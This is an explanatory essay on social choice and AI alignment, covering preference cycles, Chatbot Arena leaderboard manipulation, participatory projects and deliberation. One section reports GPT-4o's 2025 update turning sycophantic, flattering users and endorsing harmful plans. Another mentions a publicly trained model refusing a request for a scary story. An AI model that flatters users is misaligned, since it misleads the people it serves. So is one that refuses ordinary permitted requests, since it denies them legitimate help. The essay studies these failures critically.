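Barbaro and Kurella think cycles are rare because people judge parties largely by ideology. The earlier result about single-peaked preferences requires everyone's ranking to fit along one line, which never happens in a large country. But it may be enough to make cycles rare if most people's rankings nearly fit. In the Netherlands in 2017, about 80% of respondents had single-peaked rankings of three parties, and fewer than 20% put the centrist party, D66, last.

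The same election shows why close majorities need not lead to a cycle. D66 beat the conservative VVD by 342 to 327, and the VVD beat the Greens by 376 to 368. A cycle could have appeared if both majorities had reversed while D66 still beat the Greens. Only voters who rank the Greens first, the VVD second and D66 last would help reverse both, and they were just 50 of the 938 respondents. Voters with the opposite ranking would enlarge both majorities, and all others would help reverse at most one. A random change in the sample is therefore unlikely to reverse both.

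This explanation may not carry over to other subjects. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) examines a varied collection of contests, including sports results treated as votes. Of these contests, 86% had a Condorcet winner, and another 8% had an option that tied at least once but never lost. In the remaining 6%, every option lost to some other option, so there must have been a cycle. Cycles were much more common in rankings of cities, where 37% had a Condorcet winner, another 28% had an unbeaten option, and the remaining 35% had a cycle. Cities have no obvious left–right scale, and kidney policies may not have one either.

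More options also create more chances for a cycle. Nine parties form 84 sets of three, while 100 possible responses from a language model form 161,700. If 0.06% of those sets were cyclic, as in Barbaro and Kurella's data, there would be about 100 cycles. Even if one response beat all the others and every cycle lay below it, the cycles would distort the rewards in RLHF, which gives every response a score.

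*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* proves that cycles become almost certain as responses are added. One version of the proof assumes that every possible ranking is equally likely. Voters don't rank that way. Barbaro and Kurella could reject random ranking for 1,422 of the 1,429 parties and candidates they tested. Preferences about responses to a prompt are probably not random either, but election data can't show how far from random they are.

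### Cycles in feedback on language models

The largest public records of such feedback come from Chatbot Arena, where users compare responses from two anonymous models. Researchers have tested whether one score per model can explain the votes, a stricter requirement than having no Condorcet cycles.

Suppose voters prefer model A to B 60% of the time and B to C 60% of the time, so the odds are 1.5 to 1 in each case. Under the Bradley–Terry formula the odds multiply, so A should beat C by 2.25 to 1, or 69% of the time. If A beats C only 55% of the time, no set of Bradley–Terry scores fits all three results. A still beats both of the others, and a Condorcet cycle would require A to win less than half of its comparisons with C.

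*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) measures how badly a single set of scores fits votes comparing models. It starts from 57,477 comparisons between 64 models and drops ties and pairs with fewer than 100 decisive votes, which leaves 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of 32 models. Some misfit would occur by chance even if the scoring formula were true, so the paper simulates 2,000 sets of votes from the best-fitting scores. The real votes showed more circular misfit than expected by chance (*p* = 0.008). This is good evidence against the formula for these models, but it does not show how many majority cycles the votes contain.

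*Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) finds that the scale of a comparison varies between pairs of models, so votes on some pairs are closer or more lopsided than the difference in scores implies. If this were the only problem, the model with the higher score would still win each comparison, and there would be no Condorcet cycles.

In another analysis of Arena data, *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026), GPT-4 beat every other model selected for the study, but there were ties or cycles among the other models. The comparisons use observed win rates, so some of the inconsistencies may be due to chance.

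None of this directly measures cycles in the data that developers use for RLHF. Arena users write their own prompts, so model A may beat B mostly on programming questions while B beats C mostly on poetry. A cycle between models could then arise even if people agreed about every response. To find out how often responses to the same prompt form cycles, researchers would need many people to compare the same large set of responses, which is expensive.

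Developers also use language models as judges in place of people. If a single judge prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, there is a cycle even before anyone combines several judges' preferences. In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) therefore check whether models that judge long answers to questions have transitive preferences, and whether they favour longer answers or answers in a particular position.

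### Manipulation of a chatbot leaderboard

Researchers can detect a cycle from a full set of ballots, but they can't tell from the ballots alone whether people ranked sincerely. If three annotators who rank the responses A, B, C report A, C, B to help A win, their reports are identical to those of people who really hold that ranking. Dowding guesses that at most 5% to 10% of voters vote tactically. Mackie's failure to find successful manipulation is weaker evidence than Barbaro and Kurella's failure to find cycles, because a scheme that worked and stayed secret would not appear in the historical record.

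Evidence of manipulation tends to come from people who can see more than the votes. Chatbot Arena is the best-documented example involving AI. A high place on its leaderboard is good publicity, so companies have a reason to influence the ranking.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (*The Leaderboard Illusion*, 2025) found that some companies had tested many private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and published only the best result. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. Publishing only the best result can raise a company's score even if every voter is honest and the versions are equally good. If each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest of 27 scores will be about 20 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues also found that the site showed some companies' models far more often than others', which gave those companies more data on what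 users like.

In April 2025, Meta took second place on the leaderboard with an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had tuned for conversation. The publicly released version later ranked far lower. The site's operators said Meta should have made the difference clearer, and they changed their submission rules.

Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, estimated from past votes that a few hundred false votes could raise a model's rank. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, estimated that a substantial change would take roughly a thousand votes. They also worked with Chatbot Arena's developers on defences, some of which the site adopted. Both papers used simulations to demonstrate the weakness, and neither documented anyone exploiting it.

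The documented cases involve companies choosing what to submit and what to publish, rather than voters lying. In Baum's terms, these are manipulations of measurement, which a strategyproof voting rule would not have prevented. Problems with the record persist after the rules change because researchers continue to use the old votes. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* had to check whether its result was due to the site's heavier sampling of newly launched models, and found no sign that it was.

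### Honest approval that misled training

Feedback can make a model behave worse even when nobody is trying to manipulate the feedback. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it was sycophantic, flattering them and agreeing with whatever they said, even when they described harmful plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

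OpenAI (2025) explained the failure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, so the company released it.

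As far as anyone knows, the people who clicked thumbs-up were sincere. Someone who asks about a weak business plan may enjoy hearing that it is brilliant and regret the praise after losing money, but their rating records only the first reaction. A rule that gives people no reason to lie would have produced the same result, and so would a larger sample of ratings, because the raters shared the same error. OpenAI's account does not show how much of the harm came from the ratings and how much from the other changes.

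### Misreporting when honesty is the best policy

If strategic lies are hard to detect, designers might prefer a mechanism under which lying never helps, so that they can trust what people report. The United States already uses one to match medical students with hospital training programmes. Students rank the programmes, the programmes rank the students, and an algorithm tries each student at their first choice. Each programme provisionally keeps the applicants it ranks highest and rejects the rest. Rejected students go on to their next choice, where they compete on equal terms with those who listed it first. A student therefore loses nothing by first listing a programme that will probably reject them.

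Rees-Jones and Skowronek (2018), in *An experimental investigation of preference misrepresentation in the residency match*, tested whether people rank their options truthfully. They gave 1,714 medical students who had just been through the real match a similar task for money. The researchers set the value of each place, so they knew every participant's true ranking, which can't be known from real ballots. They found that 23% of the students submitted a different ranking.

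These students were well educated, had just used the same kind of mechanism for one of the biggest decisions of their careers, and could only lose by misreporting. Members of the public answering questions about an unfamiliar algorithm may do worse. A proof that a rule is strategyproof still holds, but it shows only that people can't gain by misreporting, and some will try anyway. Their errors may not cancel out. For example, if people tend to rank ambitious choices lower because they expect to be refused, the combined ranking will understate how much everyone wants them.

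## Projects that put public preferences into an algorithm

A few projects have attempted most or all of the steps in turning public preferences into software, from choosing participants to changing an algorithm or the written rules behind one. There are too few to say how often they succeed, but they show how the obstacles arise in practice and how often designers resolved one by making the decision themselves.

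### The Moral Machine and the German ethics commission

The Moral Machine, which supplied the data for the driverless-car voting system, drew by far the most participants. In *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018), Awad, Dsouza and colleagues analysed about 40 million choices from 233 countries and territories. Participants strongly preferred to spare people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

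The strength of these preferences varied between countries. Awad and colleagues grouped 130 countries into three clusters by how similarly their visitors answered. The preference for sparing the young was weaker in the cluster that includes Japan and Saudi Arabia, and stronger in the one that includes much of Latin America. A worldwide average therefore depends on how many visitors each country contributes. A designer could instead weight countries by population, or program cars differently in each country, and the cars would behave differently as a result. The visitors were also self-selected, and most were men in their twenties or thirties who had been to college.

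In June 2017, an ethics commission appointed by Germany's transport minister published 20 rules for automated driving. One of them prohibits any distinction by personal features, such as age or gender, when an accident is unavoidable. Under the same rule, general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. The commission's experts arrived at the rules by discussion, without counting anyone's preferences.

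The prohibition conflicts with one of the public's three strongest preferences. Awad and colleagues did not think officials had to follow the public on this, but warned them to expect a backlash if they gave children no special status. Germany's parliament sided with the commission in its 2021 law on driverless vehicles, which forbids weighing human lives by personal features.

A prohibition like this works as a right because it removes a question before anyone votes on it. The Moral Machine could hardly have produced such a prohibition, because visitors had to save one group or the other and could not answer that age should make no difference.

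### Weights for kidney exchange

In a kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them trade donors. Software searches for the best set of trades, and committees usually set the weights that favour one patient over another. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, instead estimated those weights from surveys and let the public help decide which features the algorithm should ignore.

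The researchers first asked 100 online workers to name four features that an allocation policy should consider and four that it should not. Answers favoured considering age 80 times, health-related behaviour such as diet and drug use 53 times, and general health 44 times. The researchers kept only these three categories. The next, whether the patient had dependents, received 18 mentions. The instructions had used age as an example, which the researchers acknowledge probably raised its count.

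Another 289 workers then chose between every pair of eight imaginary patients. Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to all their choices gave each patient a score:

| Age | Alcohol before diagnosis | Other health problems | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 drink a month | none | 1.00 |
| 30 | 1 drink a month | skin cancer in remission | 0.24 |
| 30 | 5 drinks a day | none | 0.10 |
| 70 | 1 drink a month | none | 0.07 |
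| 30 | 5 drinks a day | skin cancer in remission | 0.04 |
| 70 | 1 drink a month | skin cancer in remission | 0.02 |
| 70 | 5 drinks a day | none | 0.01 |
| 70 | 5 drinks a day | skin cancer in remission | 0.003 |

In this version of the formula, someone has a 1/(1 + 0.24), or about 81%, chance of picking the first patient over the second. This does not mean that saving the first is worth four times as much. Freedman and colleagues used the scores only to break ties, because they had never asked anyone whether one favoured patient should come before two others. Their software finds the largest possible number of transplants and then, among the solutions that reach that number, picks the one whose patients have the highest total score.

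Using the scores only to break ties made the trade-offs they implied, which nobody had endorsed, much less important. When the researchers replaced the scores with evenly spaced ones between 1 and 0.993, in the same order, the simulated matches hardly changed. An authority may therefore need little more than a ranking to break ties.

The ranking strongly affected who was matched. In five-year simulations, the standard software matched about 62% of patients whatever their profile. The version with priorities matched the same share overall, but matched the most favoured patients nearly twice as often as the least favoured. Nearly all of the change affected patients who were hard to match because they had blood type O or a donor with type AB. Survey respondents could not have foreseen this, because the questions left out blood type.

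Freedman and colleagues advise against using their weights in a real exchange. They think patients, donors, surgeons and other hospital staff should take part, and that whoever sets priorities should be able to ask experts questions such as how skin cancer in remission affects a patient's prospects. The weights were used only in simulation, but *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) drew on survey data shared by the Duke University group behind the project.

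### A food charity's matching algorithm

In *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) worked with people who had a stake in the result, unlike the kidney survey's respondents. Volunteers for 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity, drive surplus food from shops and caterers to food pantries, shelters and similar organisations. The charity's dispatchers chose who got each donation, sometimes more than 100 times a day, and 20% of the recipient organisations were getting 70% of the donations. Sending food to the nearest recipient saves volunteers time, but donors tend to be in wealthier areas, so the poorest areas get less.

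The researchers recruited staff, donors, volunteers and employees of the recipient organisations, who together produced 23 models of how to choose a recipient. They left out the people who eat the food, explaining that these people rarely know where it comes from, that the charity had no contact details for them, and that the recipient organisations' staff could speak for them. Only one participant was not white, which Lee and colleagues attributed to relying on volunteers.

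Each participant answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two recipients should get a donation, and a program fitted weights to the answers. Many participants then wrote their own scoring rules. The 15 people who completed every session saw the fitted weights and their own rules side by side, along with cases where the two disagreed, and picked the one that represented their views better. Ten picked the fitted weights and five picked their own rules.

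This procedure shows how much people's apparent values depend on how they are asked. One staff member thought about daily operations when comparing recipients, so her fitted weights stressed travel time, while her written rules stressed poverty and income. She chose the fitted weights because she thought travel time and the date of the last donation mattered most in practice. Another participant chose his written rules because he thought policy should follow from principles rather than case-by-case reactions, even though the rules predicted only 76% of his answers and the fitted weights predicted 90%. A designer who had used only one method would have missed both conflicts. Asking each participant in person is possible with a few dozen people but would be much harder with the Moral Machine's millions.

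For every donation, each model ranks the eligible recipients, and a weighted Borda count combines the rankings. The researchers decided whom to ask about the weights, and those participants helped to set them. On average they gave staff 46% of the votes, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. There were three staff members and six donors, so each staff member's model had about 15% of the votes and each donor's had less than 2%. Almost everyone, including the donors, wanted staff to have the most influence. But staff put much more weight on travel time and on the date of the last donation than other participants did, so giving them the most votes also pulled the results towards their view.

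*WeBuildAI* (2019) tested its algorithm on 1,760 donations that dispatchers had already allocated. The half of the organisations that received least would have got about 20% of the donations, up from 5%. The median poverty rate in the areas served would have risen from 18.3% to 21.6%, and the median trip would have shortened from 6.15 miles to 5.5. These are large improvements over the dispatchers' allocations, but participation may not have produced them, because researchers who had simply decided to favour poor areas within easy reach might have done as well. The test also relied on past records, which couldn't show whether volunteers would have accepted the new trips.

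Participants generally said that taking part made the algorithm fairer and improved their opinion of the charity. One volunteer, however, trusted the charity less because she saw that staff gave little weight to poverty and access to food, the factors that mattered most to her. She still called the algorithm fair.

The team built the algorithm into the charity's software, where it lists 12 recommended recipients and a dispatcher makes the final choice. Food Rescue Hero's *People Over Algorithms* describes a current tool that suggests recipients partly by how long they have gone without a donation. That was also one of the participants' factors, but this doesn't show that their models are still in use.

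### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked Americans to write the principles, or constitution, for training a language model by constitutional AI (Huang, Liao and colleagues, *Collective Constitutional AI*, 2024).

They recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population in age, gender, income and region, but not race, because their recruitment company's data did not allow it. They included only people who had both read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilots without this filter had attracted junk answers. The sample therefore represented Americans who already followed the subject.

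Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, participants submitted 1,127 more, and 275 remained after moderation. The moderators removed duplicates, nonsense and abuse. They also removed statements they thought training could not put into effect, such as "The AI should report illegal activity." That was a judgement about what the model could do in 2023. Many models can now send messages and use other software, so moderators today might well leave that statement in.

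The team chose among the statements using a measure called group-aware consensus. Polis sorts participants into groups that vote alike, and here it found two. A statement's score is the share of one group that agrees with it multiplied by the share of the other. For example, if the larger group contains 65% of participants, a statement backed by 99% of that group and 60% of the smaller one has 85% support overall but scores only 0.59. A statement backed by 86% of each group has almost the same overall support but scores 0.74.

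The cut-off was 0.723, so the second statement would pass and the first would fail. Either group could block a statement if more than about 28% of its members declined to agree. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls the process a kind of majority rule, but the bar was much higher than a majority. But the rule protects only minorities that the sorting detects. If Polis had found three groups instead of two, a statement with 86% support in each would have scored 0.64 and failed.

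The team chose the cut-off to make the public constitution about as long as Anthropic's existing one, so that training would work the same way. The existing constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so they took the highest-scoring statements until they had the same number. Huang and colleagues say there was no true reference point for the threshold. They also merged similar statements by hand so that an idea would not gain weight because many people had submitted it. This removes near-duplicates but discards evidence of how many people cared enough to raise the point.

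Participants mostly agreed with each other. On a typical statement, the gap between the share agreeing and the share disagreeing was 75 percentage points. Most points of conflict did not make it into the constitution. One statement said the AI should put the common good above individual preferences or rights, and another said it should put personal responsibility and liberty above collective welfare. Both fell below the cut-off because the two groups disagreed. The resulting constitution is a list that nearly everyone can accept, but it leaves open whether collective welfare or individual liberty should take priority.

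The list also doesn't rank its principles, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left trade-offs to the model. One principle calls for the most helpful response, and another for the "least scary" one. When a user asked for a very scary story about death, the model trained on the public constitution refused, while the one trained on Anthropic's constitution wrote it. Participants who approved of an AI that isn't scary probably weren't thinking about requests for scary fiction, and they might have answered differently if they had seen the two responses.

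About half the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. The public one put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The team trained two models that differed only in their constitution. They performed almost equally on tests of knowledge and mathematics. On a test of whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question gives too little information, the public model showed less bias in all nine categories, including disability. Human raters saw no clear difference in helpfulness and slightly preferred the other model for harmlessness, by a 22-point rating difference that means winning about 53% of comparisons.

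This was the best-controlled test in any of these projects, and it supports the claim that changing the constitution changed the model's behaviour. But Huang and colleagues did not directly measure whether the model follows the public's principles. In early 2025, *C3AI* (2025) reported that no one had yet investigated how closely a model trained this way follows a specific principle.

In its 2024 model card for Claude 3, Anthropic said it had added a principle on respecting disability rights that came from the public constitution research. It did not adopt the public constitution as a whole, and the participants had no say in which of their principles would be used in a released product.

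### OpenAI's collective alignment

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. When OpenAI revised the document in February 2025, it mentioned pilot studies with around 1,000 people. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), published that August, describes a further exercise in which about 1,000 people judged examples of a model's responses instead of voting on principles.

About a third of the participants lived in the United States and the rest in 18 other countries, and all could read English. OpenAI tried to choose prompts whose best answer is debatable. Each prompt came with four responses, three of them generated to reflect different opinions. Each participant ranked the responses to between 5 and 20 prompts and explained the rankings.

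OpenAI compared these rankings with the Model Spec by having one of its own models, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same responses according to the document. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time on average. If that figure counts pairs of responses, random rankings would agree 50% of the time. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

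The average does not show how disagreement was distributed among participants. Everyone could have disagreed with the Spec on a fifth of the questions, or a minority could have disagreed constantly while most people hardly ever did. OpenAI focused on preferences that participants shared and left disagreement between them for future research. It also notes that the ranking model had already been trained on human preference data, which may have influenced how it interpreted the Spec. Some of the measured agreement may therefore be with earlier annotators rather than with the Spec.

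Rankings of particular responses don't specify a rule, so somebody had to infer one. OpenAI tried this in two ways. In one, a model looked for patterns in the disagreements, proposed changes to the Spec, and kept those that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the answers and drafted changes, and a model checked whether the participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher noticed that people would want a model to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent in one conversation, a preference the automated method missed. Nobody asked the participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant.

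Anthropic's participants approved general principles, which a model then applied to each response, while OpenAI's participants judged responses, and the company derived principles from their judgments. As with the three judges, the same participants might have produced different rules under the other company's method.

OpenAI's staff decided which proposals to adopt by weighing participants' preferences against safety policy, product changes already under way, and whether a model could follow the rule reliably. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), the company adopted a clarification about political content, declined to allow political content tailored to particular audiences, and deferred a proposal on erotica.

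OpenAI had sensible grounds for caution. Someone judging one persuasive message to one voter may see nothing wrong with it, but the company has to consider millions of such messages. Participants likewise judged erotica without weighing children's safety or emotional dependence on a chatbot. But weighing these concerns involves value judgements as well as technical ones, and the exercise gave participants no chance to hear the concerns and respond. OpenAI also said that changes to higher-priority parts of the Spec were less likely to be adopted, so the public had the least influence over the most important rules.

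OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists collective alignment among the forms of public feedback the company is investing in. OpenAI also released the participants' answers as a public dataset, so other researchers can check how much the participants disagreed.

### Weak tests and low stakes

The teams behind the kidney weights, the food algorithm and the two companies' exercises also produced the main evaluations of them. That doesn't make the results wrong, and the teams were candid about limitations, but researchers who spend a year on a participatory method are not ideal judges of whether it was worthwhile.

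None of the comparisons isolates the effect of consulting people, either. Lee and colleagues compared their algorithm with human dispatchers, and Huang and colleagues compared a public constitution with a company's. A more informative test would have designers write down, before any consultation, the rules they expect the public to want. Other people affected by the system could then judge the designers' version against the one based on consultation, without knowing which was which. If they saw no difference, the consultation would not have improved the algorithm, though it might still have made the decision more legitimate.

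These cases offer almost no evidence about strategic voting, because most participants had little to gain from it. The workers who compared kidney patients earned a dollar each for answers that would never affect a transplant. The constitution project's list stopped at 95 ideas, so a participant could help a favourite statement onto it by voting against popular rivals they didn't mind. But with a thousand voters and no prize, few people would have bothered. A company or political campaign would have more reason to try if the vote controlled a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users.

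Only the food charity's participants had a personal stake in the outcome. An employee of a large food pantry could honestly believe that large organisations should come first, and would also benefit if they did. As with ranked ballots, no one could tell her motive from her model alone.

Finally, people could answer only the questions that designers asked. *What if I Don't Like any of the Choices?*, which examines algorithms that assign students to schools, argues that methods based on individual preferences may hold back social justice. A parent can truthfully rank the available schools but has no way to say that there should be more good ones. The kidney survey let people decide who should get a kidney first, but not whether to spend money on recruiting more donors. The Polis site was more open, since anyone could add a statement, but moderators still decided which statements were relevant.

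## Experiments and trials of deliberation

In most of the projects above, people gave their answers alone, without having to defend them to anyone who disagreed. Supporters of deliberative democracy think people should hear evidence and give each other reasons before anyone counts their preferences. Some also make the testable claim that discussion changes preferences in ways that make aggregation easier or less important.

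### How discussion might help aggregation

In *Democratic Deliberation and Social Choice*, List (2017) favours a mixed model in which people deliberate first and then vote. He rejects as unrealistic the most optimistic claim about deliberation, that people who discuss a question long enough will agree and so won't need a voting rule. Very few organisations decide purely by consensus, and the Quakers are the usual example of one that does.

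Miller (1992) argued in *Deliberative democracy and social choice* that discussion tends to produce single-peaked preferences, which prevent majority cycles even when people have different favourites. Dryzek and List (2003) argued more generally in *Social choice theory and deliberative democracy* that deliberation can promote the conditions under which groups make meaningful decisions despite the impossibility theorems.

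Discussion could make rankings easier to aggregate. People who have to justify a ranking must appeal to considerations that others recognise, and they may find that they are all arguing about the same trade-off. They may also be less willing to misreport a ranking if they have to defend it to people who can question them. Discussion may also lead them to new options. For example, a group divided over whether to prioritise life-years or the longest wait could design a points system that counts both.

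*Meta-agreement*, the first of these mechanisms, has received the most attention. It is agreement about what a dispute is about, without agreement on the answer. *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of people choosing between sources of electricity. The participants come to see this as a choice between cost and the environment. They learn that coal is cheap but dirty, gas is cleaner but more expensive, and wind is cleaner and more expensive still (the usual view of the costs at the time). Each person then picks a favourite and ranks the others by how far they lie from it. Environmentalists rank wind first and coal last, people who care about cost do the opposite, and nobody ranks gas last, so majority preferences cannot cycle.

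### The objection to meta-agreement

Ottonelli and Porello (2012) argue in *On the elusive notion of meta-agreement* that each step of this process requires more agreement than it seems to.

If the participants agree that only cost matters, they will all rank the options the same way, from cheapest to most expensive. To disagree along a single line, they must accept that the dispute is between two values, such as cost and the environment. Anyone who thinks the real issue is who owns the power stations has to set that aside.

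They must also agree on what each option would do, and the effects they expect must put the options in exactly opposite orders on the two values. If wind turned out to be cheaper than gas as well as cleaner, the orders would no longer be opposite.

Finally, everyone must rank the options by distance from their favourite. A reasonable person may not, because the option in the middle can be a bad compromise. Suppose everyone accepts these scores for three kidney policies:

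| | Years of life gained | Respect for waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Life-years | 10 | 0 |
| Mixed policy | 4 | 4 |
| Longest wait | 0 | 10 |

Someone who cares only about years of life ranks the longest-wait policy last, and someone who cares only about waiting ranks the life-years policy last. A third person gives the two values weights of 0.52 and 0.48. With those weights, the life-years policy scores 5.2, the longest-wait policy 4.8 and the mixed policy 4, so she ranks the mixed policy last. Each policy is somebody's last choice, so the rankings are not single-peaked, even though all three people agree on the values and the facts.

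Ottonelli and Porello conclude that meta-agreement may be even harder to reach than ordinary agreement, and that it leaves little room for pluralism. This is a strong objection to the claim that good discussion must lead to single-peaked preferences, but a weaker one to the claim that discussion often brings preferences closer to single-peaked, which may be enough to make cycles rarer. Rankings can also align for shallower reasons, such as people copying the views of politicians they trust.

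### Evidence from Deliberative Polls

James Fishkin and his colleagues developed the Deliberative Poll to find out what people would think if they had time and information. Organisers interview a random sample of the public and send them balanced briefing materials. Over a weekend, the participants discuss the issues in small groups with trained moderators, question panels of competing experts, and then answer the interview questions again.

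List and colleagues compared rankings from before and after nine such polls, which covered 13 issues. To measure how close a group was to single-peaked preferences, they looked for the left-to-right order of the options that fitted the most people, and calculated

*S* = (number of people whose rankings fit that order) / (number of people in the group).

If everyone fits the same order, *S* is 1. In the Condorcet cycle over the kidney policies, the best order fits two of the three equal groups, so *S* is 2/3. If nobody reports ties, that is the lowest possible value for three options, and the lowest for four is 1/3.

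The researchers expected discussion to matter less for issues that people had already heard a lot about, and sorted the issues by how much public attention they had received:

| Public attention | Issues | Average *S* before | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Electricity policies in six Texas polls; sharing property-tax revenue in New Haven | 0.486 | +0.141 |
| Moderate | Goals for electricity supply in three of the Texas polls | 0.308 | +0.116 |
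| High | Australia's head of state; the British monarchy; New Haven's airport | 0.751 | −0.006 |

Across all 13 issues, *S* rose by an average of 0.101. The largest rise was on revenue sharing in New Haven, from 0.515 to 0.803. The four options ranged from full local control to compulsory sharing, an order participants could easily recognise. On Australia's head of state, *S* fell from 0.828 to 0.776. The issues with high attention had only three options each, which raises the minimum value of *S*, but the pattern remained after a rough correction for this.

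Agreement on first choices fell on nine of the 13 issues, so the changes did not come from people agreeing more about the best option. Participants seem to have moved closer to a shared view of what they disagreed about, though they still disagreed.

Participants also seem to have learned something rather than just copied others. On the ten issues with enough factual questions to check, *S* rose by an average of 0.147 among participants who knew more at the end of the weekend and by 0.052 among those who knew less. An experiment in New Haven helps rule out other causes. Half the participants discussed the airport first, and the other half revenue sharing. In each half, most or all of the rise in *S* on revenue sharing came while that group was discussing it.

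The polls are fairly good evidence that a well-run weekend of deliberation can make preferences on unfamiliar issues more orderly, though one of the researchers, Fishkin, developed the method. Most of the issues concerned Texas electricity, and all the evidence from outside the United States came from two polls.

The benefit for aggregation is less clear. Before the discussion, each of the 13 issues already had an option that beat or tied with every other option in majority votes, so the weekends reduced the risk of a problem that had not occurred. Afterwards, *S* was still only between 0.33 and 0.81.

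Part of the rise may also come from people forming a ranking for the first time. In one Texas poll, 149 of the 232 participants had a single first choice among the electricity policies beforehand, and 224 had one afterwards. A person who ties two options for first place has no single peak, so *S* can rise when people stop reporting ties, even if nobody reorders options they had already ranked.

### Polarisation and unequal influence

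Discussion can also distort people's views. In *Deliberative Distortions*, Luskin, Sood and colleagues distinguish three effects that critics have attributed to small groups. *Homogenisation* makes members' attitudes more alike, *polarisation* moves the group's average towards the extreme it was already nearer to, and *domination* moves everyone towards the views of some members.

According to List, researchers have often observed polarisation, especially in groups whose members already agreed. If surgeons who mildly favour the life-years policy discuss it only with each other, they may end up strongly favouring it. Mixed groups, such as those in Deliberative Polls, are at less risk because members hear objections. List also cites evidence that even like-minded groups may not polarise when the discussion is run well enough.

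A group can become more polarised and more single-peaked at the same time. If 51% of people end up at one end of a line and 49% at the other, *S* is 1 and majority voting produces a clear winner. A designer who looked only at *S* would count this as progress, even though almost half the group gets the option it likes least.

Mixing people is less effective at preventing domination. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) cites research finding that speaking time in human groups is often very uneven across status and gender. Moderators can correct for this, but they are expensive, so organisers who want to involve many more people are trying to do without them.

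Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop* reports on an online deliberation trial that the British think tank ran in the London borough of Camden. Over three sessions, 41 randomly selected residents discussed adult social care. They had a trained facilitator for part of the time and ran the discussion themselves for the rest, when the software nudged people who had not spoken. Between 83% and 93% of participants said they had opportunities to share their ideas in the groups without facilitators. But there were long silences at first, and one participant reported that two others "hardly said a word", apparently because they were nervous. A high percentage can hide this problem because the people who stay silent may be few, and their views may differ from everyone else's.

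### AI as mediator and representative

AI tools might make deliberation cheaper. The best-known early attempt is the Habermas Machine, which researchers described in 2024 and named after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who hoped that the better argument would prevail over power. As Anthis and colleagues explain, it uses participants' written opinions and criticisms to generate statements that the group might endorse. Participants often preferred these to statements by human mediators. But a statement people prefer may not settle their dispute, since they can endorse "patients deserve fair treatment" while disagreeing about who should get a kidney. When participants prefer different statements, someone still has to choose a rule for picking one.

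Other tools have had more limited aims. Anthis and colleagues mention a 2023 experiment in which an AI system's suggestions during political chats improved how participants saw the conversation without changing their views on policy. Generative social choice produces a list of statements intended to represent groups in proportion to their size, rather than a single statement for everyone.

All of these tools require people to contribute themselves whenever the process needs them. Anthis and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, instead tested *pluralistic agents*, which are AI agents that interview people and then represent them in a discussion with other agents.

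They first ran 1,000 discussions between agents representing simulated people, who had to agree on a written policy for governing swarms of AI agents. The simulated people were so easily satisfied that every discussion stopped at the earliest possible round. The researchers therefore switched to dividing a budget among four priorities, a task in which one side's gain is another's loss. On AI and privacy, for example, the priorities included consent for the use of personal data and limits on government surveillance.

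**The study with human participants.** They recruited Americans using quotas for age, gender, race and political affiliation, and analysed the 746 who passed an attention check. Each participant went through three processes in random order, on different topics:

- In *direct discussion*, the participant debated with four AI agents that played other people.
- In *pluralistic agents*, an agent interviewed the participant and then took their place in the debate.
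- In *single AI*, one system interviewed the participant and wrote the budget alone, using that interview and four invented ones.

On a scale from 1 to 10, participants rated direct discussion 7.6 on average, pluralistic agents 6.9 and a single AI 6.1. Anthis and colleagues report that the agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between a single AI and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. The difference in perceived fairness between the agents and direct discussion was not statistically significant.

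The 68% matches the results of the questionnaire that participants completed after each process, where the agents scored 0.26 standard deviations above a single AI system and direct discussion scored 0.38 above it. By the same calculation, the agents recovered 58% of the gap between a single AI system and direct discussion when participants compared the three processes directly, and 40% on the ratings they gave during each process. The agents did better than a single AI system on every measure.

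"Direct discussion" also included only one human, so the study can't show how agents compare with a conversation between people. When asked which of these they would prefer, agents or a conversation between people, participants split evenly.

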